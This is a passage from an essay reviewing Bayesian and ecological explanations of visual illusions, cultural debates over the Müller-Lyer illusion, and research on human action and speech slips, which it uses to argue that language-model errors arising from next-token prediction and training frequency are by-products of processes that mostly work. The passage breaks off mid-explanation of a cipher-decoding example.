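| Adjustment, without responses under 1 m | not given | 67 to 153 m |

All three intervals include 67 metres, although it is right at the edge of the last one. Six people gave a total of eight responses under 1 metre, which matter because the perspective explanation predicts an onset very close to the lighthouse. Kemp and colleagues suspect these participants were just pressing one button repeatedly to see what would happen. The staircase result doesn't depend on that suspicion, and it too is inconsistent with an onset near zero.

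When the same participants judged a stationary beam from the side, they had to tilt it upwards by about 10 degrees before it looked horizontal, which supports the claim that people see the beam bending down. The theory also predicts that a beam running straight across the view, at a constant depth, should seem to curve towards the viewer. The experiment did not support this. With the staircase method, people had to tilt the beam away from themselves by a median of 11.5 degrees for its depth to look constant, as predicted, but with the adjustment method they tilted it 7.8 degrees towards themselves. Kemp and colleagues consider these results unreliable, and they came from only 23 people because a programming error had spoiled the data of the first seven. Kemp and colleagues also say that a careful study with real beams would seriously undermine their model if it failed to find the effect.

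Their account leaves open whether people learn the prior or inherit it. In either case, the illusion arises because a distance that is about right for most things we look at is wrong for a beam of light high above the ground. Other factors, such as the beam's brightness near the horizon, may also contribute.

### The size-weight illusion

Some illusions go against what people expect. When someone lifts two objects of equal weight but different size, the smaller one feels heavier, even though people expect the larger one to be heavier before they lift them. A simple Bayesian observer would compromise between that expectation and the evidence of equal weight, and so perceive the larger object as slightly heavier. People perceive the opposite, which is why some researchers called the illusion "anti-Bayesian".

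Peters, Ma and Shams (2016), in *The Size-Weight Illusion is not anti-Bayesian after all*, reply that the simple model leaves out density. In their model, the observer considers three possibilities before judging weight: the objects are equally dense (prior probability 0.80), the smaller is denser (0.15), or the larger is denser (0.05).

Suppose one cube has eight times the volume of another, but signals from the hands indicate that they weigh the same. This evidence counts strongly against the cubes being equally dense, since the larger should then be far heavier, and even more strongly against the larger being denser. It fits much better with the smaller cube being denser, which becomes the most probable explanation despite its modest prior. With the settings that Peters and colleagues chose, an object that is smaller and denser should also be a little heavier than the larger one. The final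 estimate moves towards that expectation, so the smaller cube feels heavier. Without any lifting, the same model predicts that the larger cube will be heavier, as people do.

In an experiment with 30 people, the illusion grew with the difference in size between the cubes, as the model predicts. Earlier researchers found that the illusion shrinks and eventually reverses in people who have practised with small heavy objects and large light ones. The model can explain this too, because after such practice people would expect a small, dense object to be so much heavier that equal weights no longer fit, and the other two possibilities would regain influence.

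Peters and colleagues also tested a new prediction, that people who expect a greater difference in density should have a stronger illusion. They told another 30 people that the smaller of two cubes was denser, without saying by how much, and asked them to guess the relative weights by sight. A day or two later the same people lifted the cubes. Those who had expected the smaller cube to be especially heavy felt a stronger illusion. The correlation was statistically significant for five of the six pairs of cubes and borderline for the other.

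This correlation is evidence for the model, but there is a simpler explanation. People gave both answers as ratios, and someone who tends to choose extreme numbers would do so on both days. The model could also have explained a negative correlation, because a greater expected difference in density strengthens the illusion up to a point and weakens it beyond that, and the participants could have been past that point. The reply does show that the illusion is compatible with Bayesian inference, which is enough to answer the original objection. It is less convincing as proof that people perform this particular inference.

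### The charge of just-so stories

If a theorist can replace a prior that predicts the wrong illusion with a more elaborate one that predicts the right illusion, a Bayesian model might be able to explain any result. Bowers and Davis argued that it could in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, four years before the density model appeared. Their title refers to Rudyard Kipling's tales of how animals got their features, such as the camel's hump. A theorist can change the prior, the likelihood, or the utility function (which gives the value of each outcome) until the observed behaviour comes out as nearly optimal. Bowers and Davis claim that if people had behaved differently, another Bayesian theory would have justified the same conclusion.

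They also object that Bayesian researchers rarely compare their models with simpler alternatives. Perception may consist of many rules of thumb that work well enough without being close to optimal. A good rule of thumb and an optimal calculation usually give similar answers, so results that fit the Bayesian model often fit the rule of thumb just as well.

This second objection damages the argument from human precedent less than it damages Bayesian psychology. The argument's third premise requires only that the processes mostly work, not that they be optimal, so an error that comes from a good rule of thumb is still an adaptive by-product. The first objection does affect the premise, because a story that could explain any error gives no reason to think a particular error came from something useful.

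Griffiths and colleagues answer by distinguishing a framework from a model. The Bayesian approach is a framework, a set of tools for building explanations, and no single experiment can refute it, just as none could refute the germ theory of disease. A specific Bayesian model makes definite assumptions about a task, and its predictions can fail. Griffiths and colleagues deny that such models are more flexible than others, because someone who builds a neural network also chooses its structure, learning procedure and training examples. Bayesian modellers just have to state their assumptions more openly. They also don't usually aim to show that people are optimal. Griffiths and colleagues compare a Bayesian model to the theory of aerodynamics, which helps explain why wings have their shape but doesn't describe a bird's muscles and bones.

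In their rejoinder, Bowers and Davis (2012) accept that Griffiths and colleagues emphasise explanations in terms of function, but argue that a Bayesian analysis must start by assuming that people are close to optimal. They add that, in practice, researchers also treat a model's success as evidence for that assumption.

The reply about frameworks seems right, but the same question then applies to each model. Two things protect a model from the charge of being a just-so story. One is a prior measured independently of the behaviour it is meant to explain, so that nobody could have adjusted it to fit that behaviour. Griffiths and Tenenbaum did this in a 2006 study of everyday predictions, where they collected real distributions of the quantities people had to estimate. The other is a prediction made before the data were collected, preferably one that a rival theory contradicts.

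The slow-motion model's prior was not measured, and the model's best safeguard was that changing its one adjustable parameter could not reverse certain predictions. The density model's prior came partly from data on everyday objects, but Peters and colleagues raised the probability of equal density because cubes in such experiments look alike. The density model also made a new prediction about individual differences.

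The lighthouse study has both protections, but for different numbers. Kemp and colleagues did not yet have the laser measurements when they designed the experiment, so they used a prior built from artificial scenes of rectangles at various distances. That prior gave an onset of about 75 metres, and they publicly recorded a prediction of 50 to 100 metres before collecting data. The staircase median fell inside that range and the adjustment median fell outside it. They calculated the 67-metre figure afterwards, from a prior that did not depend on their participants' answers. The same calculation gives 78 metres for a lighthouse 34 metres high and 89 metres for one 38 metres high. Nobody has yet reported an experiment at those heights, so these figures could serve as advance predictions from a measured prior.

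## Illusions as products of the environment's statistics

Like Bayesian explanations of illusions, ecological explanations rely on what is usual in the world, but they involve weaker claims about the viewer. They start from measurements of how real scenes produce images. If vision has come to match the regularities in those measurements, it will misjudge images that break them, even if the brain calculates no probabilities.

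The approach predates the laser scans that Kemp and colleagues used for the prior in their lighthouse study. They cite the psychologists Egon Brunswik and Joe Kamiya for the idea that perception is adapted to natural scenes. In 1953, Brunswik and Kamiya measured photographs to test whether neighbouring lines in an image are more likely to belong to the same object when they are close together. People group lines as if this were true, and the measurements gave some support to that assumption.

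### From laser scans to percepts

A laser range-finder sends out light in a known direction and uses the light that returns to measure the distance to the nearest surface. Researchers can sweep it across a scene from a camera's position to get a distance for every point in the photograph. They can then search the photograph for a pattern, such as a line of a certain length and slant, and look up the real size of whatever produced it. By repeating this across many scenes, they can learn how often each pattern occurs and what usually produces it.

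The neuroscientist Dale Purves has used such counts to explain many illusions. For example, a line's apparent length depends on its slant. A line about 30 degrees from vertical looks 10 to 15 percent longer than a horizontal line of the same length. In *Will understanding vision require a wholly empirical paradigm?*, Purves, Morgenstern and Wojtach (2015) compare apparent length at each slant with the frequencies of slanted lines in laser-scanned scenes. Both curves are lowest for horizontal lines, peak at 20 to 30 degrees from vertical, and dip at the vertical.

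Purves's approach uses frequencies to rank each pattern among others of its kind, then predicts the percept from that rank. Suppose a line is longer than 60 percent of the horizontal lines that scenes project into the eye, but longer than 70 percent of the lines at a steeper slant. It should look longer when it is steep. *An Empirical Explanation of the Speed-Distance Effect* applies the same ranking to simulated moving objects. An object that moves partly towards or away from the viewer covers less distance in the image than in space, so images contain more slow motion than the world does. This could explain the slow-motion prior that Weiss and colleagues had to assume, although the result comes from a simulation rather than measurements of real scenes.

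Purves and colleagues call their account "wholly empirical". They deny that vision recovers or even estimates the real length of anything. In their view, creatures whose nervous systems happened to link a common pattern with a useful response left more offspring, and over many generations the responses came to follow the frequencies of the patterns. Learning within one lifetime can add to this. Purves and colleagues compare perception to a reflex, partly because people perceive complex scenes in about 80 milliseconds, roughly the time a signal takes to reach the visual cortex. But a fast response can still be an estimate, since the MotionNet network also responds in one quick pass and its output is an estimate of speed.

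They also conclude that perceptions do not correlate with physical properties such as the length of lines. This seems too strong. If slant changes apparent length by 10 to 15 percent, a stick twice as long as another will still look longer at any slant.

This matters for the argument from human precedent, whose third premise is that human errors come from processes that mostly work. In Bayesian accounts, perception works when its estimates are close to the truth, while in Purves's account it works when it leads to useful behaviour. Illusions can be adaptive by-products in both, but only the Bayesian version implies that the underlying process usually gives us true beliefs, as Dennett expects of a process shaped by natural selection.

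### Three explanations of the Müller-Lyer illusion

In the Müller-Lyer figure, a line looks shorter when its fins fold back over it, like arrowheads, and longer when they spread outwards, like an arrow's tail feathers. The British psychologist Richard Gregory proposed in 1963 that vision treats the fins as signs of depth. Arrow tails resemble the far corner of a room, where the walls meet the floor and ceiling, and arrowheads resemble the near corner of a building seen from outside. An edge three metres away has to be 1.5 times as tall as an edge two metres away to produce an image of the same height. Vision therefore enlarges whatever seems farther away, which helps it judge the size of real corners but distorts the lines in a flat drawing.

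If Gregory is right, the illusion is an adaptive by-product. However, the illusion occurs even without anything that looks like a corner. Semicircles, squares or dots can replace the fins. One version has no lines, only nine dots in three groups. Another uses faces in profile, where the gap between two noses looks different depending on whether the people face each other or face away.

Howe and Purves (2005), in *The Müller-Lyer illusion explained by the statistics of image–source relationships*, kept Gregory's idea that the illusion reflects past experience but replaced his guess about corners with measurements. They laid templates of the two figures over laser-scanned scenes and, wherever a template fitted, looked up the physical length of whatever in the scene matched the central line. This source was more likely to be long for the figure with arrow tails than for the one with arrowheads.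 The scenes were mostly grass, trees and gentle slopes, and they concluded that corners contribute "little if anything" to the effect.

*Are All Spatial Reference Frames Egocentric?* summarises their explanation of why hills and trees favour the illusion. The parts of a scene that match an arrowhead figure tend to lie in one plane, while the parts that match an arrow-tail figure are less likely to. This would matter because points on separate surfaces are often at different distances from the viewer, which makes the gap between them longer than it looks in the image.

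This explanation is closer to a Bayesian one than Purves's later account is. Howe and Purves asked how probable each physical source is given the image, which is a posterior probability. Ten years later, Purves and colleagues wrote only about how often image patterns occur and which responses to them proved useful. The same laser scans can support either description, so we can't tell from a good fit to the illusion whether the viewer estimates anything.

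The third explanation is that people acquire the illusion by living among buildings. Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits tested nearly 2,000 people in 16 societies and published their full results in 1966. Each person saw twelve versions of the figure and said which line was longer. The claims that Westerners are especially susceptible and the San of the Kalahari nearly immune come from these data. Segall and his colleagues suggested that people in "carpentered" surroundings had become susceptible through seeing straight edges and right-angled corners. Joseph Henrich and others later used the study as their leading example in arguing that psychology relies too heavily on people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

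### The case against a cultural origin

Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that the cultural explanation is almost certainly false. Some of their evidence comes from animals. In one experiment, guppies learned to swim to the longer of two lines for food. When the lines were equally long, they chose the one with arrow tails. They had grown up in a tank with gravel and plants, and could have seen the corners of its transparent walls only from the inside. Pigeons, parakeets, capuchin monkeys and bearded dragons also show the illusion. One study found no sign of it in British pet dogs, which live among as many corners as their owners do.

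Howe and Purves's measurements also count against the cultural explanation. When they added scenes with buildings and other human-made objects, the bias in favour of the illusion was no greater than in natural scenes. Most of the people Segall's team tested lived among hills, grass and trees, so they were exposed to the same regularity.

Amir and Firestone also report a study of nine children in north India, aged 8 to 16, who had apparently been blind from birth because of dense cataracts. Surgeons replaced the lens of one eye, and the children wore a patch for 48 hours. Soon after the patch came off, the experimenters showed them several versions of the figure. All nine children judged the line with arrow tails to be longer every time. Henrich and his colleagues object that the sample was tiny, the measure was crude, and nobody knew how much the children had seen earlier in their lives.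 Amir and Firestone reply that, even with a single trial each, nine children guessing at random would have only a 1 in 512 chance of all favouring the illusion. That seems a fair answer on whether the illusion was present. The experiment could not establish whether it was as strong as in other children, so experience might still change its size.

People can also feel the illusion. In a Japanese experiment, blindfolded people traced raised versions of the figure with a finger. The line with arrowheads had to be 30 percent longer to feel equal to the other line, and 28 percent longer to look equal. People blind from birth feel the illusion at least as strongly as sighted people do. In another study, people who were more susceptible by eye were also more susceptible by touch, which suggests a common cause.

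The evidence from touch is also difficult for Howe and Purves to explain. *The Müller-Lyer Illusion in Ant Foraging* raises the objection that a blind man who recognises the illusion has never experienced the relation between images and their sources. One reply is that evolution, rather than individual experience, fitted vision to natural scenes. This would explain the results from newly sighted children, but it doesn't obviously explain those from touch, because a finger on a ridge receives no flat projection of a distant scene.

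Amir and Firestone do not commit to the scene-statistics account. They use it to argue that if the environment produces the illusion, a natural environment is enough. They think several mechanisms may contribute. One candidate is a kind of averaging, in which the length of the whole figure affects the judgement of the central line. The figure with arrow tails is longer overall, so its central line would be judged longer. Averaging could explain the versions with dots and could operate in touch. It might be a by-product of a useful process, but defenders of this explanation would need to identify that process.

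To examine the differences between societies, Amir and Firestone went back to the records of the 1966 study and found that most of the groups lived among right angles. Only the San and the Zulu lived mainly in round dwellings, and the Zulu were slightly more susceptible than average. The Bété of the Ivory Coast, who had rectangular houses with rectangular doors and windows, were among the three least susceptible groups. The 1966 researchers had estimated how carpentered each place was from a single questionnaire that one person at each site filled in.

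Segall's team had also discarded many people's answers, in some groups more than half. They excluded some people for choosing the line with arrow tails every time, which might indicate carelessness but is also what a very susceptible person would do. They acknowledged that the full data would have put the Zulu closer to the Western groups. They also worried about translation, and one experimenter admitted an impulse to correct people who gave unexpected answers.

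Other early studies gave conflicting results. The anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported in 1905 that the Urali and Sholaga of India, who lived in thatched huts in the jungle, saw the illusion more strongly on average than any other group he tested, including the English. Amir and Firestone's reanalysis confirms that they differed from the Toda, another Indian group, but not that they differed from the English. The old data are probably too poor to show whether societies differ in how strongly they see the illusion. Better evidence from animals and blind people makes it very unlikely that buildings create the illusion.

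Research in Namibia comes closest to a reply. *Beyond Muller-Lyer* compares how city dwellers in Britain and the United States and people in a Namibian town and rural villages see illusions other than the Müller-Lyer. It reports profound differences, including in the Café wall illusion, where rows of staggered tiles make parallel lines look tilted. Another example is the Coffer illusion, a pattern in which people can see either rectangles or circles. According to *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion*, 97 percent of the British and American participants saw only rectangles or saw them first, while 96 percent of Himba villagers saw only circles or saw them first.

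These results challenge the wider claim that culture has little effect on basic vision, but they don't revive the cultural explanation of the Müller-Lyer illusion. The Coffer pattern is a different kind of case because it contains both shapes, so neither group is mistaken. Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* adds that attributing the Coffer result to the shapes of people's houses would take more research.

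The dispute is a reason for caution when using the Müller-Lyer illusion, a favourite example, in the argument from human precedent. The illusion is lawful and persistent, and it now looks more widely shared than many psychologists believed. But after more than a century of research, psychologists still haven't settled whether it is an adaptive by-product.

### Efficient coding and aftereffects

Someone who watches a waterfall for a while and then looks at the rocks beside it will see the rocks drift upwards. This is an aftereffect, an illusion that follows prolonged exposure to one kind of stimulus. Aftereffects also occur with colour and texture. They depend on what the viewer has seen in the last few minutes, whereas the regularities behind Purves's explanations hold over lifetimes or longer.

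The usual ecological explanation is efficient coding, a hypothesis associated with the neuroscientist Horace Barlow. Nerve cells have a limited range of signals and work best when they use most of it for what is common. Suppose a cell can send only ten distinguishable signals, and almost every speed in view lies between 0 and 5. If it spaces its signals evenly from 0 to 100, one signal covers nearly everything in view. If it uses nine of them for speeds up to 5, it can distinguish the common speeds well but cannot tell faster ones apart. When the surroundings change, the cell has to change its code, which takes time.

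Laparra and Malo (2015), in *Visual aftereffects and sensory nonlinearities from a single statistical framework*, explain how this leads to the waterfall illusion. In a standard model of vision, each motion sensor's response is its input divided by a quantity that grows with the recent activity of similar sensors. In simplified form:

response = input / (1 + recent activity)

Suppose stationary rocks give the upward and downward sensors an input of 1 each. If neither has been active recently, both respond with 1, and the equal responses indicate that nothing is moving. Suppose that after the waterfall, recent activity is 1 for the downward sensors and still 0 for the upward ones. The rocks now produce a downward response of 1/2 and an upward response of 1. Later stages of vision process these responses as if the sensors had not adapted, so the rocks seem to rise.

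To explain why sensors should adapt in this way, Laparra and Malo calculated from natural scenes how a set of sensors should respond in order to transmit the most information or make the smallest errors. The best responses shifted with the surroundings in the way that produces aftereffects. They conclude that these illusions are "not arbitrary failures of the system". They also argue that a theory should derive the behaviour from the goal, and that naming an advantage of adaptation isn't enough.

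The waterfall illusion differs from the Bayesian examples in its direction. A prior pulls perception towards what is common, so an observer who had simply come to expect downward motion should see the rocks sink. Efficient coding instead predicts the upward motion that viewers see. The illusion is still a by-product of a useful adjustment, which helps the viewer see small differences in the moving water.

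### Gibson's objection

The psychologist James Gibson developed a different ecological approach, in which animals perceive by exploring their surroundings. A viewer who walks around an object receives a series of images, and far fewer scenes could produce the whole series than could produce any one image. Psychologists in this tradition object that many illusions depend on preventing such exploration. The Ames room, for example, is a crooked room that looks rectangular through a peephole, but anyone who walks inside can see its real shape. If illusions occur mainly when an experimenter restricts the view, studying them may teach us little about ordinary vision. The objection also applies to the laser scans, which record scenes from a fixed position.

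Purves and colleagues agree that several viewpoints help us identify what we are looking at, but they deny that this explains why simple patterns look as they do. The illusion remains when a viewer moves her head in front of a slanted line or a Müller-Lyer figure. Some illusions also occur without drawings or special equipment. Visitors see phantom lighthouses from an ordinary beach. In the Ponzo illusion, converging lines make one of two equally sized objects look larger, and experimenters have reproduced it by placing objects in an open field. The guppies were also swimming freely when they chose the line with arrow tails.

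Gibson's followers can claim some support from studies of action. *Are All Spatial Reference Frames Egocentric?* cites a review of 33 studies in which people pointed at Müller-Lyer figures. The illusion typically didn't affect their pointing when they could see the figure as they pointed. This suggests that people can act accurately on something they misjudge, which limits the harm illusions do. If anything, this helps the third premise of the argument from human precedent, since a process that rarely misleads us in practice mostly works.

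### What an ecological explanation must supply

An ecological explanation has to specify the environment to which the system is supposed to be adapted, and this choice affects the result. For a language model, the environment would be its training text. Howe and Purves used scenes with few human artefacts because they thought such scenes had mattered most in the evolution of vision. Kemp and colleagues used a scanner at about eye height with a range of 120 metres. They had to use its data instead of Yang and Purves's because the earlier measurements stopped at 36 degrees above eye level.

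The regularity must also be measured separately from the illusion. Gregory's explanation based on corners was a plausible guess, and Segall's team had only rough estimates of how carpentered each society was. Howe and Purves improved on both by counting how often image patterns occur. Purves and colleagues accept that their theory would be false if these frequencies failed to predict any of the basic qualities we see.

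Finally, something must have caused the system to match the regularity. Natural selection, learning or a limited range of signals could have done so, but a resemblance between two curves doesn't establish that any of them did. In the touch version of the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, scene statistics correctly predict the error but may not cause it. A better test is to change the environment and see whether the illusion changes too, as Rideaux and Welchman did when they retrained MotionNet on altered images.

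## Human slips and the role of frequency

The argument from human precedent relies on slips as well as illusions. In a slip, a person fails to do or say what they intended. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, gives the example of driving to the fish store after work by a route almost the same as his route home. If he forgets about the fish at the point where the two routes separate, he drives home instead.

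In a mistake, by contrast, the plan itself is wrong. A driver who goes to the fish store because she wrongly thinks it is open carries out her plan as intended. Norman therefore doesn't count errors in choosing goals, making decisions or solving problems as slips. Unlike the viewer of an illusion, someone who makes a slip usually gets the same thing right at other times.

The boundary isn't always sharp. One man answered his office phone by bellowing "Come in" at it. He may have misjudged the situation for a moment, or a habit may have taken over. Norman thinks most slips have several causes.

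### Capture errors

Norman examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection. He explains them by schemas, units of memory that each control part of an action. The intention to drive home, for example, activates the schemas for steering, braking and following the route. Each schema then takes effect when it is active enough and the situation fits it well enough. A very active schema can therefore take effect in a situation that fits it only loosely.

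A capture error happens when someone starts one sequence of actions and a similar but more frequent or better-learned one takes over. Norman's classic example comes from William James, who described absent-minded people going to their bedrooms to dress for dinner, taking off one garment after another, and getting into bed. Recent use can have the same effect as frequent use. Someone who had recently been playing cards was counting pages at a copying machine and went from ten to "Jack, Queen, King."

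*From little slips to big disasters* (2017) describes research in which people kept diaries of their slips. They slipped most often in familiar places, such as kitchens and offices, and during tasks they rated as frequent, recent and largely automatic. Often something had distracted them when they needed to make a choice. According to *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, fatigue, fear and noise also make errors more likely, but are neither necessary nor sufficient for an error to occur.

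The diaries are weaker evidence for the role of frequency than they seem. People spend much of their time doing familiar things in familiar places, so most slips would occur there even if every task carried the same risk. The direction of capture errors is more informative. Someone who drives home most evenings has many more opportunities to go to the fish store by accident than to go home by accident. If frequency made no difference, accidental trips to the store should be more common, but in the capture errors that Norman describes, the more frequent action replaces the less frequent one.

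Many other slips have little to do with frequency. A student at a salad bar, holding croutons in one hand and a five-dollar bill in the other, put the bill in his mouth. A runner who was counting steps answered a woman's "Good morning" with "Thirty-three." In both cases the wrong action was something the person was already doing or about to do. Norman gives no percentages for the different kinds of slip, because observers choose what to record, so we can't use his collection to estimate how many slips are due to frequency.

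### Reason's account of retrieval

The psychologist James Reason, who supplied many of Norman's examples, later proposed a mechanism that covers words and facts as well as actions. In his book *Human Error* (1990), he argues that when the search for an item in memory is under-specified, people tend to produce something familiar that suits the context. The process has four steps:

1. The situation and the person's intention provide cues. For the driver, these are the road, the time of day and, if he still has it in mind, the fish.
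2. The cues bring to mind whatever resembles them. Reason calls this similarity-matching.
3. If one candidate fits much better than the others, the person uses it. If several fit about equally well, the cues have not specified which one is needed. The person may be distracted, may know too little, or may have only vague cues to work with.
4. The candidate that the person has used most often then wins. Reason calls this frequency-gambling.

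Similarity corresponds roughly to the likelihood in Bayes' rule, and frequency to the prior. But Reason's account doesn't require people to combine them as Bayes' rule prescribes.

Slips with names fit the second step well. Memory Key's *action slips* summarises five surveys, with more than 1,700 respondents, about calling familiar people by the wrong name. The wrong name usually belonged to someone in the same kind of relationship, as when a parent calls one son by the other's name. These results don't test the fourth step, because they don't show whether people substitute names they say often for names they say rarely more than the reverse.

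### Inducing slips of the tongue

Slips are too rare for researchers to wait for them, so Baars, Motley and MacKay (1975) caused them in the laboratory. *The lexical bias effect in experimentally elicited Swedish phonological speech errors* (Roskvist, 2025) describes their method. Participants silently read a series of word pairs, each shown for about a second, and said a pair aloud when they heard a sound. If that pair was "barn door", the pairs before it might be "dart board", "duck bill" and "dig buck", which all begin with *d* and then *b*. Some people then said "darn bore", which they rarely did without the preparatory pairs.

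Baars and colleagues tested whether such swaps form real words more often than nonwords. They used closely matched pairs, such as "could gore", which becomes "good core", and "cook goes", which becomes "gook coes". The swaps that made real words were more common, whereas both kinds should have been equally common if people were only muddling sounds.

In the second experiment of McMillan, Corley and Lickley (2009), *Articulatory Evidence for Feedback and Competition in Speech Production*, the target pairs were nonwords. Swapping the first consonants turned some pairs into real words, such as "feep kive" into "keep five", and others into different nonwords, such as "feeb kise" into "keeb fise". When the list also contained real words, participants made more swaps that produced real words. When it contained only nonwords, the two kinds of swap were about equally common. Full swaps made up 8.2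 percent of responses.

That is a high rate for this method. Nooteboom and Quené (2008), in *Self-monitoring and feedback*, surveyed published experiments and found rates from 0.8 to 8.2 percent. They also added up the results of eight later experiments, keeping completed swaps apart from those that speakers interrupted, usually after the first sound:

| Type of swap | Would form real words | Would form nonwords |
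|---|---|---|
| Completed | 234 | 132 |
| Interrupted | 172 | 177 |

The eight experiments had 10,880 test trials. If half tested real-word swaps and half tested nonword swaps, speakers completed about 4.3 percent of the possible real-word swaps and 2.4 percent of the nonword swaps. The bias is clear in the total but varies widely between experiments, with real words making up 47 to 88 percent of completed swaps. Roskvist found a strong bias in Swedish, and earlier experiments had found it in English, Dutch and Spanish, but some collections of everyday slips do not show it.

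Scientific American explains that swaps happen because people plan several words ahead, so the sounds of neighbouring words are active at the same time and can interfere with each other. Baars and colleagues proposed one of two competing explanations for why the results tend to be real words: speakers silently check what they are about to say and catch nonwords more easily than words. This would explain why the bias disappeared in lists of nonwords, where checking for real words would be pointless. A later experiment provided other evidence that people check their speech in advance. Participants made fewer swaps that would have produced taboo words, and when they avoided one, their skin still showed a stress response, as if they had already formed the word in their heads.

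The other explanation is feedback. Planning a word activates its sounds, and the sounds in turn strengthen any word that contains them. This gives extra support to a real word that someone is about to say by accident, but not to a nonword, because nonwords aren't stored in memory. Hartsuiker, Corley and Martensen repeated the comparison of lists in *The lexical bias effect is modulated by context*. They found that lists of nonwords made real-word swaps rarer, whereas the checking explanation relied on mixed lists making nonword swaps rarer. They concluded that feedback produces the bias and that checking then adapts to the list. Nooteboom and Quené also found evidence for both processes.

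McMillan and colleagues looked for the bias in tongue movements. They showed people pairs such as "tum gop", where swapping the first sounds gives "gum top", and sometimes asked for them in reverse order. Sensors on an artificial palate recorded where seven speakers' tongues touched the roof of the mouth. The first sound of a word was closer to the competing sound when a swap would have formed real words. The measurements included responses that a listener might have classed as correct, so the bias isn't limited to outright slips.

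Both explanations attribute the bias towards real words to a useful process. Silent checking catches many errors before anyone hears them, and feedback usually strengthens the intended word. But these experiments compare words with nonwords, not common words with rare ones, so they support a preference for the familiar, which is a weaker claim than Reason's about frequency. The effect of the preparatory pairs is closer to a capture error, because the pairs make one order of sounds common for a few seconds and people then use it when the next pair requires the opposite order.

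### The Moses illusion

Erickson and Mattson (1981) found that most people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the man in the story was Noah. This error is called the Moses illusion, but it is more like a slip than a perceptual illusion. The person has the relevant knowledge but fails to use it, and the error disappears as soon as someone points it out.

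Reason's second step explains much of this. "Animals", "ark" and "of each kind" all point to one story, and Moses, another Old Testament figure, fits it well enough to go unnoticed, as Richard Nixon would not. Frequency matters less here, because the question supplies the wrong name and people only have to overlook it. They do retrieve the number two, which is the familiar answer to a familiar question.

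Overlooking a wrong word is often helpful, as an exchange in Norman's collection shows. One person sees another cutting loose threads with the scissors they keep for trimming hair, and objects, "That's a hair comb." The listener apologises, fetches another pair, and later reports having understood the objection despite a vague feeling that something was wrong. A listener who insisted on an exact match would have looked for a comb. The Moses illusion could be a by-product of the same tolerance, which lets people understand each other despite constant small errors.

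Some people who answer "two" may have silently corrected the question, in which case they made no error. Gigerenzer argued similarly about people who read "probable" as "plausible" in the Linda problem. But anyone who is surprised to hear that the question said Moses can't have corrected it.

### How slips are systematic

Human slips follow regular patterns, at least in large numbers. When experiments induce people to swap sounds between words, the results are real words more often than nonwords, and when people say the wrong name, it tends to come from the right category. These patterns appear in several languages and among many people, but particular slips often aren't shared. For example, only someone who has been playing cards is likely to count "nine, ten, jack."

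Human slips are seldom repeatable. Even after preparatory pairs designed to cause a swap, people make a full swap less than one time in ten. Most people miss the error in the Moses question, but they are unlikely to miss it again once they have learned the trick.

Slips also do not usually persist. People correct many of them immediately, and sometimes stop themselves before the action is complete, but only if they notice the slip. One van driver wanted his passenger to adjust the mirror but asked him to adjust the window. The puzzled passenger asked several times what he meant, and each time the driver repeated the request. Norman suggests that the driver was checking whether he had pronounced "window" properly, which he had, and not whether it was the right word.

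### Is the bias towards the frequent a useful one?

A simple calculation supports calling the slip an adaptive by-product. Suppose the driver goes home on 95 evenings out of 100 and to the fish store on the other five, and is equally likely to lose track of his plan on any of them. When he does, he can't tell from the road which way to turn. If he always turns for home, he will be right 95 percent of the time. If he chose each route as often as he normally takes it, he would be right 90.5 percent of the time (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905). Always turning for home is therefore his best strategy, even though it is wrong whenever he meant to go to the fish store.

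The gamble is sensible only after the driver's attention has lapsed, so one could object that he should not have lost track. A possible reply comes from Norman's theory, in which most of an action runs without further attention once a skilled driver has formed the intention. This leaves him free to talk to a passenger or think about something else. If he attended to every turn, he would prevent some capture errors but lose much of the benefit of being skilled.

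A better objection is that frequency doesn't measure how bad each error would be. Suppose the rarer destination is the airport. If missing a flight is more than 19 times as bad as making an unnecessary trip there, the driver would do better to turn for the airport whenever he has lost track, although he would usually be wrong. A bias towards the frequent is therefore useful only where errors in either direction are about equally bad, or where people pay more attention when the stakes are high.

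The argument also needs more direct evidence. The diaries and the induced swaps show which way slips tend to go, but not what people would lose without the bias. An experimenter could teach people two similar routines, vary how often they practised each, and distract them at the point where the routines diverge. If the more practised routine took over, and people who relied on it more also did better on ordinary trials, the case would be much stronger. Norman thought capture errors were especially likely to be reproducible in a laboratory.

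For now, capture errors are plausibly by-products of a useful habit, and useful processes explain at least the bias of induced swaps towards real words. The student who put a five-dollar bill in his mouth is harder to fit into the argument's third premise, that human errors are excusable because they come from processes that mostly work. Yet nobody doubts that he could tell money from croutons, perhaps because he tasted the bill and stopped himself. A person notices that an action is wrong by comparing it with what he meant to do, so correcting a slip is evidence of what he meant to do.

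## Model errors traced to next-token prediction and training frequency

Reason thought that when several memories fit a situation about equally well, people tend to produce the most familiar one. McCoy and colleagues predicted something similar for language models. They started from the task on which developers first train a model, rather than from a collection of mistakes, then worked out what errors that task should lead to and tested for them. Their account is the main support for the fourth premise of the argument from human precedent, that processes which mostly work explain the errors of language models too.

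### Predicting errors from the training task

McCoy and colleagues call their method the teleological approach, from *telos*, the Greek word for a goal. Biologists reason the same way. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries seeds and digs them up months later, relies on its stores much more than the scrub jay does. A biologist could predict from this alone that nutcrackers have better spatial memory, and they did better when Balda and Kamil tested both birds in 1989.

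The approach also predicts weaknesses, because something that developed for one purpose may serve another badly, as the human taste for fatty food now does. Language models developed by predicting text, and people now use them to answer questions and write computer programs. From this mismatch McCoy and colleagues derived three predictions:

- *Output probability*: a model will be more accurate when the correct answer is probable as a piece of text.
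- *Task frequency*: a model will be more accurate on tasks that are common in its training text than on rare tasks of the same complexity.
- *Input probability*: a model will sometimes be more accurate when the question is a probable piece of text, but this will matter less.

The predictions apply even to tasks that have a single right answer and a fixed procedure that finds it however unusual the text is. McCoy and colleagues predict that some problems will be harder for models than others, but they don't claim that models can't solve the hard ones.

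### Why the likelier sentence wins

Suppose a model has to decode a message in a cipher that shifts every letter along the alphabet. The encoded message is the input, the decoded sentence is the output, and the model has to find the output that is most probable given the input. By Bayes' rule,

P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input)

The last term is the same for every candidate sentence, so it doesn't affect which one ranks highest. The likelihood, P(input | output), measures how well a sentence fits the encoded message. The prior, P(output), is how probable the sentence is as English, whatever the message.

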